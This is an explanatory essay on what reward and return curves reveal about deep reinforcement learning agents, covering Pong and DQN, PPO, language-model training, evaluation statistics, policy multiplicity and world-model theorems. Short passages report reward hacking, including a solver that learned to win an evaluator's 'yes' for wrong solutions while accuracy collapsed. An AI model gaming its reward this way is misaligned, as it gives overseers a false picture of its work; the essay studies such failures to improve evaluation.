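# What reward does and does not show about what a deep reinforcement learning agent has learned

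## How a deep reinforcement learning agent is trained, scored and inspected

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot or a set of exam questions, and receives a number, called the reward, that grades the outcome. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, training adjusts a neural network, which is a large stack of simple arithmetic operations whose output depends on thousands or billions of numbers called weights. The agent's strategy develops during training instead of being written by a programmer, and it is spread across the weights, so people can't identify it simply by reading them.

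Researchers judge a trained agent mostly by the total reward it collects. A high total shows that the agent does well at the task as scored, but not how it does so or whether it would still do well if the task changed a little.

### Pong, from pixels to points

Pong, Atari's table-tennis video game, was one of seven games that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) used in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* to show that a single network design could learn to play from the screen image alone. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes going from raw pixels to joystick moves without hand-made features as a major achievement. In the version now in common use, documented on the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, the agent moves the right-hand paddle and a built-in computer opponent moves the left. The screen is a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. The agent has six actions: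 do nothing, fire, right, left, right with fire, and left with fire. The agent gains a point when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses one when the ball passes its own.

At each step, the agent receives an observation (the screen) and selects an action, and the game returns a new screen and a reward. The reward is the change in score, so it is zero on most steps. In the 2013 set-up, each chosen action lasted four frames. The program also shrank the screen to a grey square of 84 by 84 pixels and fed the network the last four of these squares together, since one still image does not show which way the ball is travelling. Even four images do not show the full state of the game, so Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, argues that researchers should treat Atari games as partially observed problems.

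An episode is one complete run of the task, here a game to 21 points. The return is the sum of rewards over the episode, so in Pong it lies between −21 and 21. During training, later rewards usually count for less:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future points count. With γ = 0.99, a point scored 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point scored now, and with γ = 1 it counts in full. Castro notes that most agents are trained to maximize the discounted sum, while papers on Atari report the plain sum, so the published score is not quite what the agent was trained to maximize.

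For Pong, Mnih and colleagues reported an average return of −20.4 for random play, −3 for an expert human and 20 for their trained network. A return curve plots such averages against the amount of training.

The agent uses two functions, a policy and a value estimate. The policy takes an observation and gives an action, or a probability for each action. The value estimate predicts the return still to come, either from a situation, written V(s), or from taking a particular action in that situation, written Q(s, a). This prediction changes before the score does. In the submarine game Seaquest, the 2013 network's value estimate jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit, and fell back once the enemy had gone.

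One network can compute both functions. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) typically used a single stack of layers that scans the image for visual patterns, followed by two outputs, one giving the action probabilities and the other a single number for the value. The two outputs share all the earlier layers, so the agent uses the same features to predict value and to choose actions.

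### From reward to weights

The delay between an action and its reward makes training difficult for any method. In Pong, the stroke that wins a point comes well before the point is scored, and what the paddle does in between makes no difference.

The 2013 method, called DQN for "deep Q-network", deals with this by learning values. Its network has one output per action, each an estimate of Q, and the policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. During training the agent also acts at random, always at first and one time in ten later on, so that it tries actions it would otherwise miss. The program stores the latest million steps, each consisting of a screen, action, reward and next screen. It draws 32 of them at random and computes a target for each, equal to the reward plus γ times the highest Q estimate for the next screen. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared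 gap between the target and the current estimate. Suppose the network's estimate for "left" is 0.50, the reward is zero, and the highest estimate for the next screen is 0.80. With γ = 0.99 the target is 0.79, so the estimate for "left" goes up. Over many such updates, the reward for scoring a point raises the estimates for earlier and earlier actions, back to the stroke that caused it.

Actor-critic methods adjust the policy, called the actor, directly, using a value estimate called the critic. In A3C, the best-performing method in the 2016 paper by Mnih and colleagues, many copies of the agent play at once. After a handful of steps, each copy adds the rewards received to the critic's forecast of later reward, then subtracts the critic's forecast from the start. The difference is the advantage, which measures how much better things went than expected. A positive advantage makes the action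 taken more probable in that situation, and a negative one makes it less so, while the critic learns to forecast more accurately. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which reuses each batch of experience several times. To limit how far these repeated updates move the policy, PPO removes any gain from changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%. If an action that had probability 0.30 turned out well, raising its probability past 0.36 brings no further gain. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random play scored 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 with no limit.

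Neither family of methods has a term for why an action worked. An update strengthens whatever the network was computing when the reward came, whether that computation relied on what made the action work or on a cue on the screen that happened to coincide with the right move.

### Language models on the same scheme

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models on questions whose answers a program can check. In *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026), the state is the prompt and the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a checking program gives one reward when the answer is complete. For models trained on human preferences, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a setup in which the whole answer is a single action and there is usually no discounting. He also notes that, unlike in the Atari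 case, the reward comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer, and learning starts from a network that already writes fluent text, whereas DQN started from random weights. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from that starting point.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a well-known example. The model wrote a group of 16 answers to each question. Fixed rules graded each answer by comparing its final result with the known one or by running its code against tests, and gave further credit for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Training used no critic. An answer's advantage was its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Leaving the format credit aside, if 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73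 and each wrong one about −0.58. The group average replaces the critic's estimate because, as *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) points out, it is itself an estimate of the question's value under the current policy.

The same paper shows how coarse the signal is, since every token in an answer shares one advantage. If a solution reaches the right number despite a faulty step, training reinforces that step as much as the sound ones. Even so, accuracy on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. This accuracy curve serves the same purpose as the return curve in Pong. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had found them open to reward hacking, where a model collects reward without doing what the designers wanted.

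### What an observer can know about an agent

A Pong agent's return is its average score, such as 20 points a game, and gives only minimal information about the agent.

An observer who records the games also knows which action the agent took on every screen it met. The recording may show habits that the score does not, such as always waiting with the paddle in the same corner.

The agent's decision rule is what its policy responds to, and how, in every situation it could meet, including screens that never came up in training. This rule is much harder to know. The input to the 2013 network consists of 28,224 pixel values, which can combine in too many ways to list in a table, so an observer can only test the rule on a sample of screens.

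The computation that produces the actions consists of what the layers extract from the image and how that leads to "left" or "right". By the layer sizes that Mnih and colleagues give, the Pong network has roughly 680,000 weights. Anyone with the file can read all of them and run the network on any screen they draw, but each run yields only one more recorded action. Understanding the computation would mean being able to predict that action before the run.

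The weights fix the decision rule, the rule and the game together fix what happens in play (up to chance), and play fixes the return. Inferring in the other direction is harder because each step leaves several possibilities open. According to the Farama Foundation's Atari documentation, the original games contain no randomness, so an agent could reach the highest scores by memorising one good sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. Its return would match that of an agent that tracks the ball in Pong, and if every game began the same way, its recorded games could match too, move for move. Only testing the agents in an unfamiliar situation or inspecting their computation would distinguish them. The current standard version of Pong is designed to create unfamiliar situations. With probability 0.25, it repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose.

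*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) classifies research on explaining agents using different distinctions. It sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a stretch of play or a single action, and separates methods built for a specific type of network from those that treat the agent as a black box and work from its behaviour. A black-box method can describe the decision rule, well or badly, but not the computation behind it. For many purposes this does not matter, because two networks could choose the same action on every screen through different arithmetic, and a designer who cares only about behaviour would have no reason to prefer either. Studying the computation would help such a designer mainly by revealing the decision rule without requiring them to think of the right screen to test.

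### The argument in three premises

The case for looking inside agents rests on three claims:

1. Return is the dominant measure of what an agent has learned.
2. High return can coexist with a wrong decision rule, that is, one that earns high return in training but departs from what the designer intended in situations that matter.
3. Internal diagnostics, meaning readings taken from the network or its training process and not from the score, reveal things that return curves do not.

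If all three hold, a researcher who checks only the return curve will sometimes approve an agent that has learned the wrong thing, even though further inspection could have revealed the problem.

Castro writes that progress in the field is "typically quantified via accumulated rewards", and complains that showing how well an agent performs has crowded out asking how and why it performs that way. Reward can also be averaged over different periods, and the choice can change which algorithm ranks first. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two other algorithms on 49 Atari games. By average return over the whole of training, PPO won 30 games and ACER won 18. By average return over the last hundred episodes, ACER won 28 and PPO won 19.

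It is hard to deny that the second premise is possible, since the memorising agent satisfies it. In a similar real case, an earlier method that evolved its networks by selection reached 19 points in its best game of Pong, and Mnih and colleagues observed that it relied heavily on finding one fixed sequence of states that amounted to an exploit. They thought its strategies were unlikely to survive random disturbances, but they did not test this. Researchers still dispute how often this happens in agents trained with ordinary care, and how much harm it does.

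Most of the disagreement is likely to be about the third premise, specifically the words "return curves". A sceptic can accept that the training curve misses a fault and reply that the remedy is a better score, obtained by changing the game in a known way and measuring the return again, without inspecting the network. A diagnostic therefore has to find faults that such tests miss, or find them sooner or with less effort. It also has to be right, and disagreeing with the return curve doesn't prove that it is. In the 2013 experiments, for example, the average return on Breakout and Seaquest fluctuated so much during training that progress looked unsteady, so the researchers also tracked the network's value estimates on a fixed set of screens. These rose smoothly, which the researchers took as a sign of stable learning. But a value estimate is the network's forecast of its own score, and it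 can rise while the play stays the same. Heat maps, which show how strongly each part of the screen affects the network's output, also need to be checked against something other than themselves.

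## What a return measures, and how far research relies on it

### How often papers report return

The first premise is that return is the dominant measure of what an agent has learned. Statements of this premise are easier to find than counts that support it. Castro asserts it without giving figures. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to running experiments, write that the "overwhelming majority" of research describes how well an agent solves a problem, but they don't give a count either. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, remark in passing that people mainly use rewards to interpret how well an agent is learning.

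In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) reviewed the 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 131 (91%) compared the performance of two or more methods, while 51 (35%) included an experiment designed to find out how an algorithm works. These counts don't show which measure of performance each paper used.

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) counted the measures reported in 75 papers on teams of cooperating agents. Half the papers reported a win rate, 31.3% reported return and 14.6% reported reward. Return was not the most common measure, which goes against a literal reading of the premise. But in a game that gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the average return equals the win rate. The premise therefore holds in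 the looser sense that researchers mostly judge agents by how well they do at the task. Both counts stop at 2022, and neither shows how many papers report only task performance.

### From one episode to a published score

A published score is usually an average of averages. In the protocol that Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, follow for Atari, a run means training one agent from scratch. The finished agent then plays 100 episodes, and its average return is the score for that run. Researchers repeat this with several random seeds, which are numbers that fix the program's random choices, such as the starting weights. To combine games with different scoring, they put each score on a common scale:

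normalised score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

With the 2013 figures for Pong, the trained network scores (20 + 20.4) / (−3 + 20.4), or about 2.3 times the human level. Castro notes that the "human" in this formula is usually the games tester that Mnih and colleagues employed for a later version of their study. Finally, researchers take the mean or median over all the games.

If we compare algorithms by dividing their score on each game by a reference algorithm's score and averaging the ratios, the choice of reference can decide which one ranks higher. Suppose algorithm A scores 10 on one game and 20 on another, and B scores 20 and 10. With A as the reference, B averages (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25 and A averages 1. With B as the reference, A averages 1.25 and B averages 1. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) point out this flaw in averaging ratios in *Evaluating the Performance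 of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*.

The sum of rewards used in training also differs from the published score, which leaves out discounting. Castro describes how Atari researchers also clip every reward to between −1 and 1 during training, so that one learning rate suits every game. The agent then earns the same clipped reward for a 1-point target as for a 1,000-point target, although the second adds 1,000 times as much to the game's score.

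Papers also differ in when they measure return. Some average it over the last training episodes, while others report the best evaluation score from any point in training. Agarwal and colleagues rescored an older algorithm, DER, with the more generous protocol that had been used for a newer one, CURL. DER scored far above CURL's published result, so CURL's apparent improvement over DER had come from the change in protocol.

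Return also depends on how the game is set up. Castro trained DQN on five Atari games and varied how many frames each action lasts and how many recent screens the network receives. Both had a large effect on return, as did the set of available joystick actions and whether an episode ends when the player loses a life or only when the game is over. Two popular software libraries end the episode at a lost life by default and two others do not, so two laboratories can report results for the same algorithm and game after training on different tasks.

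The ranking of algorithms can also depend on which tasks are included in the average. When Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, a successor that adds several improvements, the order changed with the choice of games. Gorsane and colleagues found the same on a set of StarCraft battles. An algorithm called QMIX clearly beat its rival VDN over all 14 maps, but over a plausible selection of six, the two performed equally well and VDN learned faster. Castro also cites earlier work in which the ranking was highly sensitive to the length of training, which is 200 million frames in the standard Atari experiment and 400,000 in a popular short one.

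Tuning can outweigh all of these. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must respect safety limits, includes a task called Point Push. Three algorithms built on PPO scored between 25 and 34 on it. Lowering PPO's limit on policy changes from 30% to 10% raised all three scores to about 81, overtaking a competitor.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Mountain Car, a small test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, shows what can go wrong with few seeds. The agent loses a point at each step, and the standard version ends the episode after 200 steps. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to evolve new learning algorithms, found that runs of its best program either solved the task at about −130 or failed at exactly −200. No run scored close to either reported average; these were −178.6 over three seeds, two of them failures, and −144.9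 over ten seeds.

Agarwal and colleagues measured this effect on a larger scale. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see what a laboratory with only that many runs would have reported. Laboratories normally used 3 to 10 runs at the time, but the median scores varied so much between sets that a reliable comparison would have taken 50 to 100. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, one algorithm presented as an improvement had only a 40–50% chance of beating its predecessor on a randomly chosen game.

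The first of their two main fixes is to publish an interval instead of a single number. A program randomly draws a new set of runs from the existing ones, game by game and allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. In *CRAX*, the half-width of such an interval averaged about 90% of the score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. But on two of the eight tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with twenty, because the first three runs happened to get similar scores.

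The second repair is the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of runs and averages the rest. If eight runs score 0, 1, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12 and 60, the ordinary mean is 14.1, higher than seven of the eight scores. The interquartile mean is 10, and it would still be 10 if the two worst runs had each scored −500.

That insensitivity is useful when one extreme result dominates an average over many games, but on a single task it can hide the runs a designer needs to know about. Patterson and colleagues found rare, catastrophic failures of DQN on nearly every small problem they tried. In one, a few agents learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode. In another, PuddleWorld, about 5% of runs ended badly. At that rate, the probability that ten runs include no failures is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the resulting interval will then be misleadingly narrow.

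Researchers disagree about how far to trust the intervals. Agarwal and colleagues found them accurate from about 10 runs per game. Jordan and colleagues (2024) tested eight algorithms on 14 small problems and found that, with every problem weighted equally, the intervals needed around 100 runs. This test was stricter because it required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once, as a ranking does. Researchers have adopted the statistics faster than the extra runs. For example, *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) uses three runs per game and reports interquartile means with intervals from 50,000 resamplings of those runs.

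### What a more exact average leaves out

With unlimited runs and episodes, all this work would converge on the expected return of the policies that an algorithm produces. For one policy, that is

J = Σ (probability of an episode under the policy) × (return of that episode)

A situation affects this sum only through how often the agent's own play leads to it and how many points the agent gains or loses there, so a situation that never comes up has no weight. Better statistics therefore make the estimate of J more precise but no more informative about the decision rule.

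Suppose an agent's rule has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in each episode. The chance that an evaluation of 100 episodes contains no failure is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. An evaluator would need about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026), for example, uses 100 episodes for each of five seeds for some of its results. Each seed produces a different agent with its own rule, so the five evaluations together are not a 500-episode test of one agent.

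A failure that occurs during testing may still go unnoticed in the average score. If a Pong agent that normally scores 20 loses one game in 100 by 21 points to nil, its average falls only to 19.59. If a failure is triggered only by conditions that the standard game never produces, running more episodes won't reveal it, and the evaluator has to change the game.

When a problem is small enough, researchers can measure a policy's performance from every state. Jordan and colleagues did this in a maze of four rooms with a small prize ten steps from the start and a larger one at 17 steps. They calculated the return from the usual starting point and, for every square, how far the policy's return fell short of the best achievable. Agents that began training episodes in rarely visited squares improved over more of the maze, but none came close to the best possible policy across all of it. This measure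 is still built from returns, but it gives every square equal weight. It also requires knowing the best achievable return from each square, which is infeasible for Atari screens.

### The case for return

Return is a convenient measure because the training program already computes it, anyone with the same game and settings can check it, and using it doesn't require accepting a theory about what happens inside the network. It is also more useful for identifying bad agents than for confirming good ones. An agent that loses at Pong has not learned to play Pong, even if its internal features look sensible.

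Often the outcome is also exactly what the designer wants. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose reinforcement learning used only prompts with answers that a program could check unambiguously. This avoided the need for a learned reward model, whose errors could have overwhelmed the training signal. If code has to pass a thorough set of tests and does, its user may reasonably not care how the model arrived at it. A rule that fails only in situations nobody will ever meet also does no harm, but it is hard to know beforehand which situations those are.

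Scoring one agent takes little computation, but ranking algorithms takes far more. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of about 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 days of processor time. Jordan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should be used to check that an idea works outside a controlled experiment, and should no longer be the only evidence for it. That seems right, and return would still have a central role.

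### Other measures of an agent

Patterson and colleagues list several alternatives to average return, some of which are calculated from the same rewards. Learning speed is the number of steps an agent needs to reach a chosen level of performance, and stability is how rarely it drops below that level afterwards. Worst-case return suits tasks such as landing a helicopter, where one crash matters more than many smooth landings. For safety-critical work, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends averaging over only the worst few per cent of cases. In the example above, the failing episodes make up a tenth of the worst 1%, so averaging over that 1% would give them a hundred times the weight they have in the ordinary average, provided the evaluation ran long enough to include any.

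It also matters whether researchers measure returns during training, when the agent is still trying random actions, or pause training to test the current policy. The two curves can look alike, but only the first reflects the reward the agent loses by exploring.

Other measures on the list do not use reward. A researcher can watch the agent play and record which states it visits. A researcher can also examine the network for duplicate features and for interference, where learning from one observation disturbs what the network computes for others. These last two measures are internal diagnostics in the sense of the third premise. Patterson and colleagues advise including measures of behaviour in most experiments, but warn against trying many measures and publishing the one that makes a new algorithm look good.

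### Reports on training language models

Reports from 2025 and 2026 on training language models still rely heavily on reward curves, sometimes shown as accuracy curves like DeepSeek's. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that accuracy rose during training from 7% to a plateau of 50–54%. It also reports that the median answer grew from 521 to 3,917 tokens and that the share of attempts without a valid final answer fell from 41% to 3%. Part of the early gain may therefore come from the model learning to finish its answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026) likewise plots training reward beside answer length and the reward on a separate set of prompts. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) breaks reward down by type of task and cautions that the rewards of its differently trained models are not directly comparable.

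*K2-Horizon* (2026) argues that mean reward alone cannot show whether training taught a model to solve new problems or to solve more reliably those it could already solve sometimes. The developers therefore had the model attempt each task 32 times. For a version trained on office-type knowledge work, the single-attempt success rate rose from 73.3% to 89.3%. The share of tasks solved at least once in 32 attempts rose less, from 90.7% to 98.1%. Most of the gain was in reliability, though the share of tasks the model never solved fell from 9.3% to 1.9%.

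These are only a handful of reports, but they suggest that researchers now seldom report the reward curve alone. Practitioners have learned to distrust it. In *What Broke & Why*, a book on failed training runs, Verma (2026) recalls a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from a model that answered questions about each solution. With enough training, the solver learned to get a "yes" for wrong solutions, and reward kept rising as accuracy collapsed. Giving the evaluator the true answers for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. In both cases a second score revealed the problem without any need to look inside the network, which supports the sceptic's view that better scoring is the remedy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) commits in advance to testing every claim on questions kept out of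 training, and never on the training reward.

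## Why equal returns do not imply the same decision rule

Situations that never come up have no weight in the expected return, so agents that would act differently in them can earn exactly the same score. This part of the second premise follows from arithmetic and needs no experiment.

### Return as a sum over visited states

The expected return J is an average over whole episodes, but we can also add it up state by state. A state is a complete description of the situation, such as the agent's square on a grid.

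J = Σₛ N(s) × Σₐ π(a|s) r(s, a)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, r(s, a) is the average reward for doing so, and N(s) is the discounted number of visits to s:

N(s) = Pr(in s at step 0) + γ Pr(in s at step 1) + γ² Pr(in s at step 2) + …

If an agent is certain to be in a state at the start and two steps later, and only then, the state's weight with γ = 0.9 is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives an equivalent formula in which the weights add up to 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a two-state example about when to replace an engine. Without discounting, the best policy spends 66.7% of its time with the engine in good condition. With discounting, that state's weight rises to 69.0% if the engine starts in good condition, because early visits count for more.

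Suppose two policies choose the same actions in every state that one of them ever visits. A state with N(s) = 0 adds nothing to the sum, whatever the policy would do there. The weights are also the same for both policies. Both begin in the same place, so at step 0 they have the same probability of being in any given state. If these probabilities match at one step, they also match at the next, because the policies act alike in every state they could be leaving. The two policies therefore visit each state equally often and have the same return.

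Even an exact solution can leave part of the decision rule undefined. One standard method for small problems, which *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions, first finds the visit frequencies that give the highest return. It then sets the probability of an action in a state to the share of visits to that state in which the agent took that action. In an unvisited state this share is zero divided by zero, so the highest return does not determine the action there.

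An agent always starts in the same square of a 100-square grid, with four possible moves in each square, and every move works. A deterministic policy assigns one move to each square, so there are 4¹⁰⁰ such policies, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. If the agent acts in only 20 squares, the moves its policy assigns to the other 80 don't affect its return. This means 4⁸⁰ policies, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, make exactly the same moves and earn the same return. This count excludes policies that earn the same return by a different route, and an open grid of this size has 48,620 shortest routes between opposite corners.

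States that the agent rarely visits also have little effect on its average return. For example, one loss in 100 games lowered a Pong agent's average by only 0.41 points.

Training a language model leaves even more states unvisited. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token texts, so training can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

Counting policies does not show which of them training will produce. Most of the 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ grid policies move more or less haphazardly in squares off the route, and a neural network is unlikely to learn one of those. It uses the same weights for every square, so an update in one square also changes what it does in others, often sensibly. Random moves during training also give the agent some practice off its final route. The derivation proves that return does not distinguish between these policies. Which one the agent learns depends on the network's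 design, its starting weights and the order of its experience, and experiments are needed to show how much the learned policy varies in practice.

### A hundred taxis

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described how many models can fit the same data equally well while differing in which variables matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of one event. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, looked for the same effect in policies.

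In their test problem, a simulated taxi had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. Each state was ten numbers: two coordinates each for the taxi, the passenger, and the destination, plus the fuel level, whether the passenger was on board, how many jobs were done, and whether the episode was over. The researchers computed an optimal policy and recorded its action in every state. They then trained 100 networks to imitate it, changing only the random seed.

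A program compared the policies by mapping everything the taxi could do under each one. It starts from the first state, looks up the network's action, and follows every possible outcome, repeating this for each new state it reaches. This makes the comparison exact, without the uncertainty of an average over test episodes. Of the 100 policies, 82 behaved identically and completed the five jobs with certainty. The other 18 all failed at least some of the time.

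Gross and colleagues then ranked the ten features for each of the 82 policies by how strongly a small change in each feature would affect the network's output. For some policies, the fuel level ranked second and the taxi's horizontal position third, while for others the order was reversed.

Finally, they took five policies with different rankings and asked for more than five jobs. These are the probabilities of completing all of them, as Gross and colleagues report:

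| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |

At nine jobs, all five policies failed every time. The state includes the number of jobs done, so a taxi that has finished five jobs and still has work to do is in a state that the original task never produced. The five policies had different decision rules, but the five-job task never reached the states where they differed, so testing on it could not have shown that B would manage seven jobs and A would not.

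When the five policies voted on each action, they always succeeded with up to seven jobs but never with eight, where even picking one of the five at random would have worked 4.6% of the time. The researchers also considered every action that at least one of the five would take, and found that some sequence of those actions completed all the jobs, even when there were ten. The right move was therefore always among the networks' choices, but finding it took a further search with a model of the environment.

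The contribution of the feature rankings is less clear. In the 21 policies whose rankings the paper lists, the same four features always fill the top four places, so the disagreement is fairly small. The top feature is always the flag for whether the episode is over, which is a strange feature for a working taxi to depend on. All five policies in the final test had different rankings, so the test can't show whether policies with matching rankings would have diverged just as much. Gross and colleagues leave the link between rankings and particular failures to future work. They exposed the failures by asking for more jobs and measuring success again, as the sceptic would recommend.

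The networks also learned by imitation, without any reward. Each one received the right action for every state of the five-job task, which is far more guidance than a reward gives. Agents trained on reward could probably differ at least as much, but this experiment doesn't show that they do.

### What success at many goals implies

So far the agent has had a single task. According to an old idea, broad competence reveals more about what an agent has learned, because an agent can't control a system well in many ways without having learned how it works. An influential version is the good regulator theorem of 1970. Its proof allows a controller that takes the same action in every state, although people often cite the theorem as proof that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out this limitation in *General agents contain world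 models* and prove a more demanding result.

Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which state it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. They define a world model as an estimate of P for every combination of s, a and s′.

The agent takes a goal and the history so far as input and outputs an action. The simplest goals are to reach a given state now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal combines these as subgoals in a fixed order, and its depth is the number of subgoals. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report it". The agent has a failure rate δ if, on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

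Given such an agent, an observer can work out every transition probability from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a transition happens half the time and an agent has a failure rate of 10%. If the agent can handle goals of depth 101, the transition's probability can be recovered from its behavior with an error of at most 0.075. At depth 1,001, the error is at most 0.024. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but does so on goals of depth 10,001, the error is still at most 0.022. Rare events are harder to recover. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the first agent's error at depth 101 could be as large as 0.015, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent might not have learned that the transition exists.

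### How the proof works

The proof turns questions about probability into choices between two alternatives. Suppose pushing a door opens it with probability 0.3, and an observer wants to learn this probability from the agent. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can step left first and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or step right first and then have it open more than k times. The agent's first step shows which alternative it has chosen.

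The door opens at most twice in ten pushes with probability 0.38, and at most three times with probability 0.65. An optimal agent therefore steps right when k is 0, 1 or 2, and left from k = 3 onwards. The observer can calculate from the switch at 3 alone that the probability of the door opening on each push is between about 0.26 and 0.36. More pushes narrow this range. Each push uses two subgoals (get to the door and push it, then get the required result), and the first step uses one more, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21.

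An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but its failure rate δ limits the error. It can choose the worse alternative only if that alternative is at least 1 − δ times as likely to succeed as the better one. At k = 2, the alternatives' chances of success are 0.38 and 0.62, a ratio of 0.62. An agent with a failure rate of 10% must therefore still step right, while one with a failure rate of 50% could choose either alternative.

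The observer repeats this for every transition, using only the agent's first actions and without inspecting the network. The proof requires the agent to succeed on only a small set of these goals, not every goal of that depth.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random play. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which meant that the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. However, these agents were built to learn an explicit model of the environment and plan with it, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model known to be there, but not that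 training on reward alone produces one.

### Short-sighted goals and single rewards

How far ahead the goals reach matters more than their range. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal at every goal whose outcome is settled by its first action. They prove that its choices put no limits on any single transition probability. If every action has the same effect, every choice is optimal, and the observed choices would fit any probability from 0 to 1. A short-sighted agent's choices may show which of two actions is more likely to work, but not how likely either is to work.

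Most reinforcement learning falls between these cases, with one reward that the agent collects over many steps. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much such a policy reveals. They assume that the observer starts out knowing nothing, so that all possible sets of transition probabilities are equally likely. Learning which deterministic policy is optimal then provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. (Here n counts states, not subgoals.)

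With m actions and n states, there are mⁿ deterministic policies. If we swap the effects of two actions in some state, the optimal policy swaps those actions too, so every policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments to 1/mⁿ of them. This holds for any reward that varies between states, with or without discounting.

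With 100 states and four actions, the policy provides 200 bits of information about the environment. Describing the environment takes 39,600 separate probabilities, so the policy provides about one bit for every 198 of them. An agent that is optimal at one task has therefore learned only a small part of what there is to know about its environment.

In almost all of Harwood and colleagues' environments, there is only one optimal policy, so two agents with the highest possible return must act alike everywhere. These environments are an exception to the argument from unvisited states because any action can lead to any state, however rarely, so what an agent does in each state affects its return. In the grid, by contrast, an agent can move only to neighbouring squares and never has to enter the rest. But the guarantee that agents act alike requires a return that is exactly optimal. An agent that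 falls slightly short may be making serious mistakes in states it seldom enters, as the Pong example shows.

### Changes in the environment

An earlier theorem, from *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), covers agents that must cope with changes to their environment. Richens and Everitt describe the environment as a causal network, in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable's probabilities depend on its direct causes. They suppose that someone alters the environment, for instance by fixing a variable at some value, and tells the agent what has changed. If the agent makes the best decision after every such alteration, its decisions reveal the entire network upstream of the outcome it is scored on, including variables it never sees. This holds for almost all decision problems, and the exceptions are those where the numbers happen to cancel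 out.

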